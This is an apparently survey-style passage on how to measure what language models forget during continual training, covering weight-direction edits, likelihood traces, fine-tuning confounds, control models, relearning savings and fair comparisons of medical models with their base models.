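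They also tried to remove the shared shift directly. For each weight matrix in the model's main layers, they took the change since the start of fine-tuning, found the single direction that accounted for the most change, and subtracted it. As a control, they subtracted a random direction of the same size. The table shows the percentage of facts recalled.

| New facts and training step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, main direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, main direction removed |
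|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products, step 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products, step 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

The collapse therefore occurs in a pretrained model too. The old facts partly recovered on their own when the new facts were about invented people, but never when the new facts were about real products. The team's explanation is that a product's name hints at the kind of company that makes it, so the shared direction remains useful and training never removes it. This explanation needs more testing, because the two sets of new facts differ in other ways and the team studied only one pretrained model.

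Removing the main direction of the weight change restored many of the old facts in both runs. But this edit requires the original weights to work out what changed. Removing the entire change would bring back every old fact by restoring the original model, which would show nothing about what the fine-tuned weights contained. Removing one direction, about 15% of a typical change by squared size, is far more selective, but it could still partly undo the training.

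The team checked for this by comparing the edited model with the unedited model at an earlier point in the same run, when it recalled as many new facts. At step 400 of the product run, the edit raised recall of old facts from 55% to 79% and lowered recall of new ones to 66%. When the unedited model had first reached 66% on the new facts, it recalled 72% of the old ones. Stopping training at that point would therefore have achieved 17 of the 24 points gained on old facts. The other 7 support the claim that the shared direction was blocking access to old facts.

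### Likelihood after the answers stop

Another approach is to look for traces of a fact without restoring the answer. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) did this with twenty invented facts that they taught one after another to a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10°C. They compared training material that repeated the same statement in two formats with material that gave 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

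After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

The team then separately varied the training material for an early fact and for the ten facts that followed it. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the early one by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the early fact made no clear difference. How much of a fact remained accessible therefore depended mainly on what the model trained on afterwards. One possible reason is that training on a repeated statement changes the weights more than training on varied examples does. The team did not control for the size of these changes.

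They also measured the log-probability of a plain statement of each fact, which is the loss on that sentence with the sign reversed. If L is this log-probability, the share of the original gain that remains is

(L now − L before learning) / (L just after learning − L before learning).

Across three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In these cases, it kept a median of 69% of the gain.

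The 69% is the share of the gain in log-probability that remained, not the share of the statement's probability. If learning a fact raises the log-probability of the whole statement from −40 to −10, and later training lowers it to −19.3, the model has kept 69% of the gain, but the statement is about 11,000 times less likely than just after learning. It is still about a billion times more likely than before the model learned it, so some of what the model learned has clearly survived.

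It's less clear that the fact itself survived. The model may instead have kept the unusual name "Zorvathine", or the style of the training statements, which it continued to see with every new fact. A better test would score only the answer and compare its probability with that of plausible wrong answers, such as a different melting point.

The wrong answers give some further support for lost access. In the failed cases, 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later, so the newer facts seem to have displaced the older ones. But the training also damaged the model more generally. Even with varied examples, its average score on unrelated test questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only one statement per fact and did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered.

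### From small fact sets to domain corpora

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on small sets of facts. By step 400, OLMo 2 had trained on about 13 million tokens that restated at most a few thousand facts. The biomedical corpus in *Don't Stop Pretraining* had 7.5 billion tokens, which gives the individual changes that cause erosion far more time to build up.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) studied continual pretraining on real text, though most runs still used only 40 million tokens. They trained models on Korean, code or mathematics and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on other kinds of text. Much of it came from the output embeddings, the weights that turn a hidden state into a score for each token. When a token rarely appears in the new text, training keeps pushing its score down, and the standard optimiser turns these small, steady pushes into large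 changes. In the Korean runs, limiting those changes during training prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight models.

This drift also has a large component that many tokens share. Removing the shared component afterwards helped in OLMo 2, but here the best such edit recovered less than 5% of the forgetting, apparently because other changes in the same weights had come to compensate for the drift. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since Han and his co-authors measured loss instead of factual recall and edited only the output embeddings, which Palit and colleagues did not change. The results do show that preventing forgetting can be much easier than reversing it.

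A model may also be too small to hold both the old knowledge and the new, in which case no prompt can bring back everything it once knew. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that learning without forgetting requires enough capacity, in experiments that mostly used models of up to 46 million parameters.

Failing to recover a fact doesn't prove it is gone, because a better method might still find it. This makes the lost-access view hard to refute unless researchers say in advance which recovery methods they will allow. They should also try the same methods on a model that never learned the facts.

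Training a model on one research field after another could both erode facts and make them inaccessible. Physics papers use many terms that rarely appear in biomedical ones, so training on them might shift the model towards physics answers and hide what it learned about drugs. The subjects of real sentences also tend to help predict what follows, as the product names did, so further training might never reverse that shift. The fact about dravitol could then stay in the weights but never be recalled in answer to an ordinary question. None of these experiments followed facts from one large research corpus through training on another, so they can't show how much of the loss would be lost access and how much would be erosion.

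## Does fine-tuning before a test conceal what was forgotten?

Most researchers who fine-tune a model before testing it do so because a model trained only on raw text may not answer in the form the test requires. But Zheng and colleagues used fine-tuning to bring back 96% of the answers in their biography experiment, so fine-tuning before an ordinary test could hide forgetting even when researchers don't intend it to.

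Suppose a test depends on a certain set of facts. Let r be the share of them that the model can still access before fine-tuning. Let g be the share of the remaining facts for which fine-tuning or guessing supplies the right answer. The score is then

S = r + (1 − r)g.

If r is 0.5 and g is 0.8, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If r is 0.8 and g is 0.5, the score is also 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The two models get the same score, although one has kept half of the facts and the other four fifths. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A larger test would measure S more precisely, but a score of 0.9 would still be compatible with any r from 0 to 0.9.

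Comparing checkpoints from before and after the later training helps only if g is the same for both. In that case, the score changes by (1 − g) times the change in r. With g at 0.8, a 30-point loss of accessible facts lowers the score by only 6 points, which could easily go undetected with a small test set. If g is higher for the later checkpoint, the score can stay level or rise while r falls.

The formula also assumes that fine-tuning never destroys knowledge, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the factual errors that models make after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts to their forgetting what they knew before. A fine-tuned score can therefore understate retention as well as overstate it.

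Models with equal scores can also differ in how much they forget during later training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied how much of a later training set models had already seen during pretraining. After every model was trained on that set until it stopped improving, early exposure made little or no difference to performance. When the models were then fine-tuned on chemistry data, those with more early exposure forgot less.

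### Direct and fine-tuned scores for the same models

An appendix to the T5 study by Jang and colleagues gives the closest comparison between the two kinds of test. Training on news had cut T5's score on direct questions about unchanging facts from 24.17% to 12.89%, a relative fall of 47%. The team also fine-tuned the same models on KILT, a collection of 11 datasets whose answers come from Wikipedia, which T5 had trained on before the news. The table shows percentage scores for six of the datasets.

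| Dataset | Training examples | Before news | After plain training on news | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (completing a fact) | 2,284,168 | 44.64 | 44.08 | 1% |
| Natural Questions | 87,372 | 25.63 | 24.93 | 3% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 104,966 | 80.39 | 78.02 | 3% |
| TriviaQA | 61,844 | 28.38 | 26.51 | 7% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 88,869 | 17.64 | 14.36 | 19% |
| Zero-shot relation extraction | 147,909 | 4.40 | 2.04 | 54% |

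The T-REx result is the most striking, because the direct questions came from the same collection of facts. The model lost nearly half of its correct answers without fine-tuning but almost none with it. The latter difference, 0.56 points, is 28 items out of 5,000. Both this difference and the one on Natural Questions are well within sampling error.

The fall on FEVER looks small partly because the model can guess. It decides whether a claim is true or false, so it would score about 50% by chance. With g at 0.5, the formula gives an r of 0.61 before continual pretraining on the news and 0.56 after it, a relative fall of 8% instead of 3%. If fine-tuning also taught the model some of the facts, g was higher than 0.5 and the relative fall was larger than 8%.

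HotpotQA and Natural Questions have nearly the same number of training examples, yet performance fell much more on HotpotQA. Each HotpotQA question needs two or more facts, so losing any one of them is enough to cause a wrong answer. The team also fine-tuned more heavily on Natural Questions, making 45 passes through its examples, compared with 12 passes through HotpotQA at a tenth of the learning rate. The heavier fine-tuning may have reversed more of the forgetting on Natural Questions.

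### Why the T-REx score barely fell

Jang and colleagues suggest that the models may have regained old knowledge during fine-tuning, and that some test questions may overlap with the training questions. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have restored access to facts still in the weights, or some tasks may need little of the knowledge the models lost.

The amount of fine-tuning makes relearning plausible. Nine passes through 2.28 million T-REx examples come to about 20 million training items. At the maximum lengths the team allowed, these contain up to 640 million tokens, nearly as many as the 673 million in the news training. A model could learn many facts from that much material, including facts that make the test items easier to guess.

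However, a constant rate of relearning doesn't fit the numbers. As a rough calculation, take the direct scores as r. Before the news training, r was 0.24 and the fine-tuned score was 0.45, so fine-tuning supplied about 27% of the missing facts. At the same rate, the model with an r of 0.13 should have scored only 0.36 after fine-tuning, but it scored 0.44, which means fine-tuning supplied about 36% of its missing facts.

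That is what one would expect if the facts T5 had recently lost were easier to bring back than facts it had never learned. It is also what one would expect if the fine-tuning was so heavy that the starting point hardly mattered. (The calculation is rough because the direct questions cover only some of the T-REx relations, and because a single template finds only some of the facts that a model can access.)

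In the relation-extraction test, the model answers questions about 12 kinds of relation after fine-tuning on examples of 84 others. Fine-tuning can therefore teach the form of the task but few of the facts, so g is low. The score on this dataset halved, much as it did on the direct questions. The comparison suggests that practice with the format alone was not enough to bring back the lost answers, and that the T-REx examples contributed something more specific.

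It doesn't show whether that contribution was new knowledge or restored access, because access may depend on the relation. Practising questions about birthplaces might make other birthplaces accessible again without helping with employers. The test was also unusually hard for T5, which answered only about 164 questions correctly before training on the news and 76 after, so it had few correct answers to lose.

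Entity linking probably needs little of the lost knowledge. The model reads a passage and identifies which Wikipedia page a name in it refers to, and the passage often makes this clear. On AIDA, the only one of KILT's three entity-linking datasets with its own training examples, the score fell from 81.44% to 81.19%.

Results from one of the other methods show that g can vary between models. On the direct questions, the score of the modular version of T5, which had a second small encoder, fell from 24.17% to 20.29%. After fine-tuning, it scored 48.16% on T-REx, compared with 44.64% for the model that had never trained on news, and it beat that model on six of the 11 datasets. Jang and colleagues conjecture that it learned to combine old and new knowledge held in separate parameters. The extra parameters may also have made it easier to fine-tune. In either case, the modular model scored higher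 after fine-tuning even though it had lost some of its old answers.

### Very small tuning sets

Researchers can limit relearning by fine-tuning on very little data. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-2, which needed some fine-tuning before it could complete the test sentences in the right form. In a procedure they call light tuning, they trained it for one pass over 5,000 facts from the same relations as the test, or about 157 steps at their batch size. The table gives the percentage of unchanging facts that GPT-2 then answered correctly, averaged over five runs for the lower learning rate.

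| Training on news | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.11 | 38.11 |
| Plain | 35.88 | 23.03 |
| With replay | 38.93 | 32.07 |

Light tuning did not hide severe damage, since the plainly trained model still lost 40% of its correct answers at the higher learning rate. At the lower rate it lost only 6%. T5, tested without any fine-tuning, lost 28% after eight passes through the same articles at the same learning rate. The models are too different for the gap to measure the effect of light tuning, as Jang and colleagues point out, but light tuning would produce a gap in this direction if it restored some answers.

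With replay, the score ended slightly higher than it began, but this is hard to interpret as perfect retention. Jang and colleagues suppose that seeing old text during the news training helped GPT-2 adapt quickly to the old facts during light tuning. A simpler possibility is that replay taught it more. GPT-2's original training data left out Wikipedia, so the team had first trained it on part of Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. The replayed text also came from Wikipedia, so the model received more training on the source of the test facts.

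Even 5,000 examples can teach a model which answers are common. If guessing common answers worked 22% of the time, as it did in Petroni and colleagues' T-REx test, the formula would raise the plain model's loss from 6% to about 14%.

Keeping the tuning set small also does little to prevent fine-tuning from restoring access to knowledge. Zheng and colleagues' model lost most of its answers within 150 steps, and a similar number of steps might bring some back. A score after light tuning is therefore useful, but it measures what a model can access after tuning, which may differ from what it could access before.

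Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much help the tuning gave. They note that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score. Their measure adds up, over the training examples, the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, minus the final model's average loss on test examples:

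EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss).

Suppose a model has a loss of 3 bits on each of the first five fine-tuning examples, then 0.2 bits on the other 95 and on the test. Its loss above the final level totals 5 × 2.8 = 14 bits. Another model improves steadily from 3 bits to 0.2 over all 100 examples, for a total of about 140 bits. Both end with the same test loss, but the second learned ten times as much from fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues show with simple mathematical models that learning a format produces a brief early drop in loss, like the first model's.

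The measure suits general skills better than individual facts. A model that memorises random labels learns nothing that helps on new examples, so its total is near zero even though its weights have changed. A low total is therefore evidence of a hidden ability only if the final test loss is also low.

Some researchers see fine-tuning before a test as a correction, because a model that has met similar questions in training otherwise has an advantage that reflects little of its underlying ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) builds on train-before-test, in which every model practises a task before anyone compares scores. The paper replaces labelled practice examples with reinforcement learning that needs no labels. When tested directly, models ranked differently on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, but the rankings agreed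 much better after the practice.

The same reasoning applies to retention. Physics training may make a model worse at answering questions even if it retains its biomedical knowledge, and a direct test would count this as lost knowledge. Practice on questions without labelled answers is appealing because it can't directly supply missing facts, but it could still restore access to facts the model had become unable to recall. The evidence for this approach so far concerns mathematics.

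### Classifiers on frozen layers

Another way to avoid relearning is to freeze the model's weights. The researcher feeds the model the test items and trains a small separate classifier on its internal states, so only the classifier can learn.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning*, did this with BERT and three similar models. They fine-tuned each model on several labelled tasks in turn, such as sorting questions by topic, rating reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. After each task they froze the model and trained classifiers on its layers, using 1,200 examples per class. Four classifiers tested grammar, such as whether two words had been swapped, and three tested aspects of meaning.

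Relative to the original models, BERT's accuracy fell by an average of 6.5% on grammar and 0.7% on meaning, and RoBERTa's fell by 20.0% and 11.3%. The layers also kept some information that the model no longer used well. After BERT was trained to sort questions by topic and then to rate reviews, a classifier on its frozen layers still sorted the questions better than one on the original BERT.

But a classifier's accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to retention. One of the tests of meaning is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. After BERT was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on paraphrases rose above its original level, because the two tasks are similar. Training on a grammar task also raised some grammar scores above the original BERT's. Freezing the model prevents it from learning during the test, but we still can't tell whether it kept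 a piece of information or acquired something equivalent later.

The classifier also learns from more than a thousand examples per class, so it may find a solution that the model itself never used. In the formula, g is smaller than with full fine-tuning but isn't zero.

None of these classifiers tested facts, and Luo and colleagues studied labelled tasks instead of raw text. Researchers could adapt the method to a biomedical corpus by training a classifier to predict which enzyme a drug blocks, then testing it on other drugs. The classifier could learn how the model represents enzymes in general, but information about the test drugs would have to come from the frozen model.

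### Models that never learned the domain

If g is the problem, the obvious remedy is to measure it. A researcher can take a model that never learned the domain, give it the same fine-tuning and record its score. For this control model r is zero, so its score is g, and rearranging the formula gives the other model's retention:

r = (S − g)/(1 − g).

When the tested model scores 0.9, a control score of 0.8 implies that r is 0.5, and a control score of 0.5 implies that r is 0.8. The control resolves the ambiguity in the earlier example if fine-tuning supplies the same share of missing facts to both models.

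Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used controls of this kind with speech-recognition models meant to imitate children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language. They trained one model on German speech and then only on French. Its accuracy at predicting German text fell to 25.9%, about the same as the 25.4% it got from scrambled input, so by that measure it had forgotten German completely.

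The team then trained simple classifiers on the frozen layers to identify German speech sounds. In the early layers, the model that had once learned German did better than models trained only on French. But models trained on English before French also beat the French-only ones, so some of the apparent memory of German was a general benefit that training on a related language also gives. Across six pairs of languages, training on the tested language itself gave a further advantage in the early and middle layers.

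Studies of continual pretraining need both kinds of control. To measure what a model retained from biomedical papers after training on physics papers, a researcher could compare it with one copy trained only on the physics papers and another trained on chemistry papers first, then physics. Without the chemistry comparison, general familiarity with scientific writing could be mistaken for retained biomedical knowledge. All the copies would start from a base model that had probably been trained on some biomedical text already, so the comparison would measure retention of what the biomedical papers added.

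Fine-tuning may not help every model equally. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue (ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251). They counted a code as latent knowledge if the model gave it at least once in 50 random attempts before fine-tuning. The model learned these codes after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and the others after 11.4.

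A model that still stores facts it cannot access will therefore gain more from the same fine-tuning than a control that never learned them, and the formula will count those regained facts as part of r. With a never-trained control, r is best understood as an estimate of what the earlier training left behind in any form, which is closer to stored knowledge than to accessible knowledge.

### Facts kept out of the tuning set

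Fine-tuning can't directly teach a fact that isn't in the tuning set, which is why Zheng and colleagues tested their retrained model only on people left out of the retraining. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model, uses the same design to check whether the knowledge is gone. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes such a check on several common methods. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy, so those methods had mostly hidden the information.

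In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiments, the model learned far more of the facts in the tuning set than of those left out. After 20 passes, it had learned 71.9% of the codes it trained on. In a parallel experiment with a catalogue of gene functions, they trained the model on 400 terms and held back another 400. Of the held-back terms it had not known at the start, it got only 5.8% right after training. The catalogues differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but g was roughly 0.7 for facts in the tuning set and at most about 0.06 for facts outside it.

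They also found that the model was more likely to lose codes it had known from the start if they were missing from the tuning set, although there were only 43 such codes in all. A test of only the trained terms would have missed most of this loss. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations* therefore separates three groups of facts. Known facts in the tuning set show whether the model has learned the format, unknown facts in the tuning set show what it can learn, and known facts outside the set show what it has kept.

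The codes are arbitrary, so knowing one is almost no help in guessing another. Real research findings are less independent. A model that relearns the effects of several drugs in one family could guess the effect of another, even if that drug was kept out of the tuning set. Researchers would need to hold back whole families, or use a never-trained control to measure how well a model can guess.

An invented example shows how the two controls work together. Suppose physics training cuts a model's direct score on biomedical facts from 50% to 20%. The researcher fine-tunes copies from before and after the physics training on one set of biomedical facts and tests them on another. They score 60% and 55%, and a copy that never saw the biomedical papers scores 10%. The papers therefore account for 50 points of the earlier copy's score and 45 of the later copy's, so most of the drop in the direct score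 came from lost access to the knowledge. If the later copy had scored 25% instead, only 15 of the 50 points would have remained in a form that this fine-tuning could recover.

Retraining a model on some of the facts it unlearned doesn't always restore the rest. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned five topics. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of them, it correctly answered 9 of 60 questions about the other three. Within one topic, retraining on 10 questions led to one correct answer on the remaining 10. These results are some evidence that the facts were lost, but a different retraining attempt might recover more. In another of the paper's relearning tests, accuracy on unlearned facts rose to 58%.

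Whether knowledge appears to be forgotten can depend on the method used to recover it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut one model's accuracy from 78.9% to zero. Retraining brought the knowledge back, but methods that changed the weights only slightly or not at all did not. The researchers also tried retraining on unrelated material. Since such material can't teach the missing facts, recovery from it would be especially good evidence that the model had only lost access to them.

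### Relearning speed

Researchers can also measure relearning instead of trying to avoid it, by teaching the missing facts again and recording how long that takes. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this idea in 1885 in experiments on human memory. Material that someone seems to have forgotten often takes less time to learn again than it did the first time, and the difference is called savings.

The method still needs good controls, because a model may relearn a fact quickly just because the name or the type of question is familiar. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, designed an experiment to separate these effects. One of the invented facts was that Myrorak's element is zoridium. Copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B had different experience of it:

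| Copy | What it saw |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak with an unrelated code, and zoridium with another name |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

Zhou rotated the roles so that each fact appeared in every condition. All the copies then trained on the same stream of new facts, with no replay. After 100 steps, Zhou taught each of the 192 test facts again and tracked the odds of the right answer against seven plausible alternatives.

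In the first few updates, those odds rose about 19% more in the learned copy than in the control, and the advantage appeared in all three runs. The wrong-answer copy had no advantage over the control, so practice with the question alone doesn't seem to explain the savings. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning a separate group of facts the model had never seen in any form. The difference was less than one update out of about four, because these facts were very easy to teach.

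When relearning began, the learned copy had not completely forgotten and still favoured the right answer more than the control did. Zhou adjusted for this difference and the savings remained, but the adjustment involves some extrapolation. Trying to force complete forgetting ruined the model. The savings also stayed about the same from step 50 to step 250, while the learned copy's lead on ordinary questions shrank and then partly recovered. A model's answers were therefore a poor guide to how easily it could relearn.

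The speech models had forgotten much more thoroughly, but those that had once learned a language still relearned it 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it. They also outperformed models that had started with a related language. When Plantinga and colleagues replaced the earliest layers with those of a model without that earlier training, a significant part of the advantage disappeared, which suggests that those layers held some of what had survived. This was mainly information about sounds rather than the ability to recognise words.

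Savings in relearning can show that earlier training left something useful in the weights, but not how much of a fact remains or whether any ordinary prompt would retrieve it. The same is true of the raised likelihoods that O'Neill and colleagues found for facts their model could no longer produce.

The absence of savings is harder to interpret. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned networks until they stopped using rules of several levels from their original training, then trained them on the original material again. After short fine-tuning, the networks relearned the higher-level rules much faster than a new network learned them from scratch. After long fine-tuning, this advantage was gone, which is consistent with the stored knowledge having actually eroded.

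At the lowest level, though, relearning was slower than learning from scratch, no matter how short the fine-tuning had been, because the network first had to undo the suppression of the old rule. Similarly, if physics training teaches a model to favour physics answers strongly enough, it might take longer to relearn a fact about a drug than a model that never knew it, even if the fact is still in its weights.

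## Do better domain benchmark scores show new domain knowledge?

Researchers who ask how much a model retained from the biomedical papers it was trained on assume that it learned something from them, usually because its scores on medical tests went up. If something other than medical knowledge raised those scores, a later drop may not mean the model lost medical knowledge.

There is a good argument that a higher score shows new knowledge. MedQA, for example, consists of medical licensing exam questions with four or five possible answers. Unlike a ChemProt passage, an exam question doesn't state the answer, so the model has to know some medicine. If a model gets more exam questions right after training on biomedical papers, the simplest explanation is that it learned medicine from the papers.

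This argument fails if a fair comparison shows that the training didn't raise the score, or if the training raised it by teaching the model something other than medicine.

### Medical models against their own base models

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the scores really rise. They compared each of seven medical models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the general model from 2023 or 2024 that it was built from. Developers had often compared their medical models with models of a different size or design, or fine-tuned one model and only prompted the other.

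The tests were 13 sets of exam-style questions, nine of them medical subjects from MMLU. For most models, the team tried 11 prompt layouts with 10 sets of three solved examples and kept the combination, out of 110, that did best on separate validation questions. They selected prompts separately for every model and test. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models, and counted a tie if the interval included zero.

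On average, the medical models won 12.1% of their comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. BioMistral-7B had six of the eleven wins and OpenBioLLM-70B had four, and neither model lost any comparisons. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost on 12 of its 13 tests.

A tie here is weak evidence that two models are equally good. The medical genetics test has only 100 questions. If only one of the two models is right on 20 of them, the medical model must get about nine more right than its base model to count as the winner. The test could therefore miss useful gains or, equally, losses.

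Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, added three more medical models, questions about clinical notes, and a comparison after fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the medical models won, tied and lost. (The first row differs slightly from the earlier figures because it pools all comparisons instead of averaging over models.)

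| Test | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Exam questions, three examples, letters only | 11.2 | 74.2 | 14.6 |
| Exam questions, after fine-tuning | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes, three examples, letters only | 33.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

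Clinical notes are closer to what a hospital would use a model for, and their jargon and clipped grammar make them very different from research papers. The medical models lost more than half of the comparisons on these notes when given three examples. The longer notes did not fit alongside three examples, so the team could use only three of the eight datasets, and the result is based on only 30 comparisons.

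### How a shared prompt creates a gain

Most developers of these medical models had reported improvements. One reason for the disagreement is that evaluators often give both models the same prompt.

Let M(p) be the medical model's score with prompt p, and B(p) the base model's. Let m be the best prompt for the medical model and b the best for the base model. Someone who uses m for both will report a gain of

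M(m) − B(m) = [M(m) − B(b)] + [B(b) − B(m)].

The first bracket is the difference in scores when each model uses its own best prompt, and the second is how much the base model's score drops when it uses the other model's best prompt instead. Suppose the medical model scores 62% with its best prompt, and the base model scores 55% with that prompt but 63% with its own. The reported gain is 7 points, the sum of −1 from the first bracket and 8 from the second.

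The effect can be large, as it was for Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical version of Llama 2. When each model had a prompt chosen for it, Clinical-Camel won none of its 11 exam comparisons with Llama 2 and lost four. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won six and lost none. On one test, apart from the solved examples, the prompts chosen for the two models differed mainly in whether the question followed "\*\*Question\*\*=" or "### Question:".

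Ignoring ties exaggerates the gain further, because every small difference then counts as a win or a loss. In the 2024 study, the medical models won 9.4% of exam comparisons when the prompts contained no solved examples. This rose to 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose prompts only for the medical models and stopped counting ties.

Picking the best prompt for each model could hide a real advantage of medical training. Ordinary users don't try out 110 prompts, so they would benefit from a medical model that worked well with almost any wording. A single prompt chosen to suit the medical model doesn't measure this advantage either, so the average score over many prompts would be a better test.

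### Answer format and option order

The required answer format also affects the comparison. In the main experiments, the models wrote free text, and the team marked an answer wrong if it named several options or just repeated the list. In the "letters only" rows of the table, the models could output only an option letter.

Restricting answers to letters cut the share of losses on exam questions from 38.2% to 14.6%, so many of the losses were probably failures to answer in the right form, which are weak evidence of what the models knew. The share of wins hardly changed. The letters-only results therefore weaken the case that medical training did harm, but they don't strengthen the case that it helped. BioMedGPT-LM-7B's results changed the most. On clinical notes without solved examples, it often refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant, and it lost all eight comparisons. It won four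 of them when it was restricted to letters.

The order of the options can also affect the score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions on a medical benchmark and chooses A for all the others. If A is correct for 25% of those, the model scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. If further training changes its default from A to C, and C is correct for 35% of them, the score rises to 61%, although the model has learned no medicine. Later training on physics could reverse the change, and the model would seem to have forgotten some medicine. Testers can guard against this by asking each question several times with the options in different orders, though lucky guesses would still need a separate correction.

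### Knowledge that a prompt fails to show

Medical training may teach a model some medicine even if it doesn't reliably raise the score. Fine-tuning results from Jeong and colleagues suggest this. After fine-tuning on exam questions, the medical models won 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 points. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, which had lost almost every comparison when prompted, won on three of four tests. Its medical training had left it with something useful for exams that prompting did not bring out. The medical models' advantage was small, though, and nearly disappeared on clinical notes.

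Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) had already described this pattern in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*. They trained separate copies of LLaMA-7B on biomedical abstracts, financial news and court opinions, and tested each copy in up to three ways. One test, a knowledge probe, resembles the LAMA test of individual facts.

| Test | Biomedicine, before | Biomedicine, after | Law, before | Law, after |
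|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 44.2 | 41.7 | 34.2 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.2 | 66.5 | 42.0 | 45.4 |
| Knowledge probe | 36.5 | 36.9 | 45.0 | 45.6 |

Cheng and colleagues had no probe for finance, where the prompted score fell by 1.0 and the fine-tuned score rose by 1.0. They conclude that training on raw domain text adds knowledge but damages the model's ability to answer prompts.

The evidence for damage is fairly good. Nearly all of the fall in biomedicine came from two of the five tasks, ChemProt and PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts. Both usually supply the passage the model needs, so lost medical facts are an unlikely cause. The score on licensing exam questions dropped by only one point, and by 0.1 in a 13-billion-parameter model. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that three families of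 medical models did worse than their general counterparts at judging reports of clinical trials, although a model can check most of the criteria from the report alone.

The evidence for added knowledge is weaker. If the models before and after training gave different answers to one probe question in ten, it would take a test of about 25,000 questions to distinguish a rise of 0.4 points from noise. Scores after fine-tuning rose more, but that rise may partly reflect familiarity with the style of biomedical writing.

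A flat or falling score doesn't show that a model learned nothing. The model may have learned facts that the prompt failed to elicit, or learned some while losing others. There may also have been little left to learn, because general models have often already trained on PubMed, the main source of text for most of these medical models.

### Practice that looks like knowledge

To repair the damage, Cheng and colleagues turned each raw text into a reading exercise, using a simple program that searched the text for patterns and added questions after it. For example, the title became the answer to a request for a summary, and two sentences joined by "Therefore" became a question about whether one implies the other. The team also mixed in general instructions with model answers that weren't specific to the domain. The table gives the average prompted scores.

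| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Reading exercises and instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

In finance and law, training on general instructions alone produced at least three quarters of the full method's gain. Adding raw domain text lowered the scores in both domains. Someone who saw only the first and last rows would probably have credited the whole gain to financial and legal knowledge.

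In biomedicine, by contrast, instructions alone slightly lowered the score. The full method gained 3.1 points, but its score on the exam questions fell from 34.5 to 33.1. The gain came from the other four tasks, which depend more on reading and classifying text.

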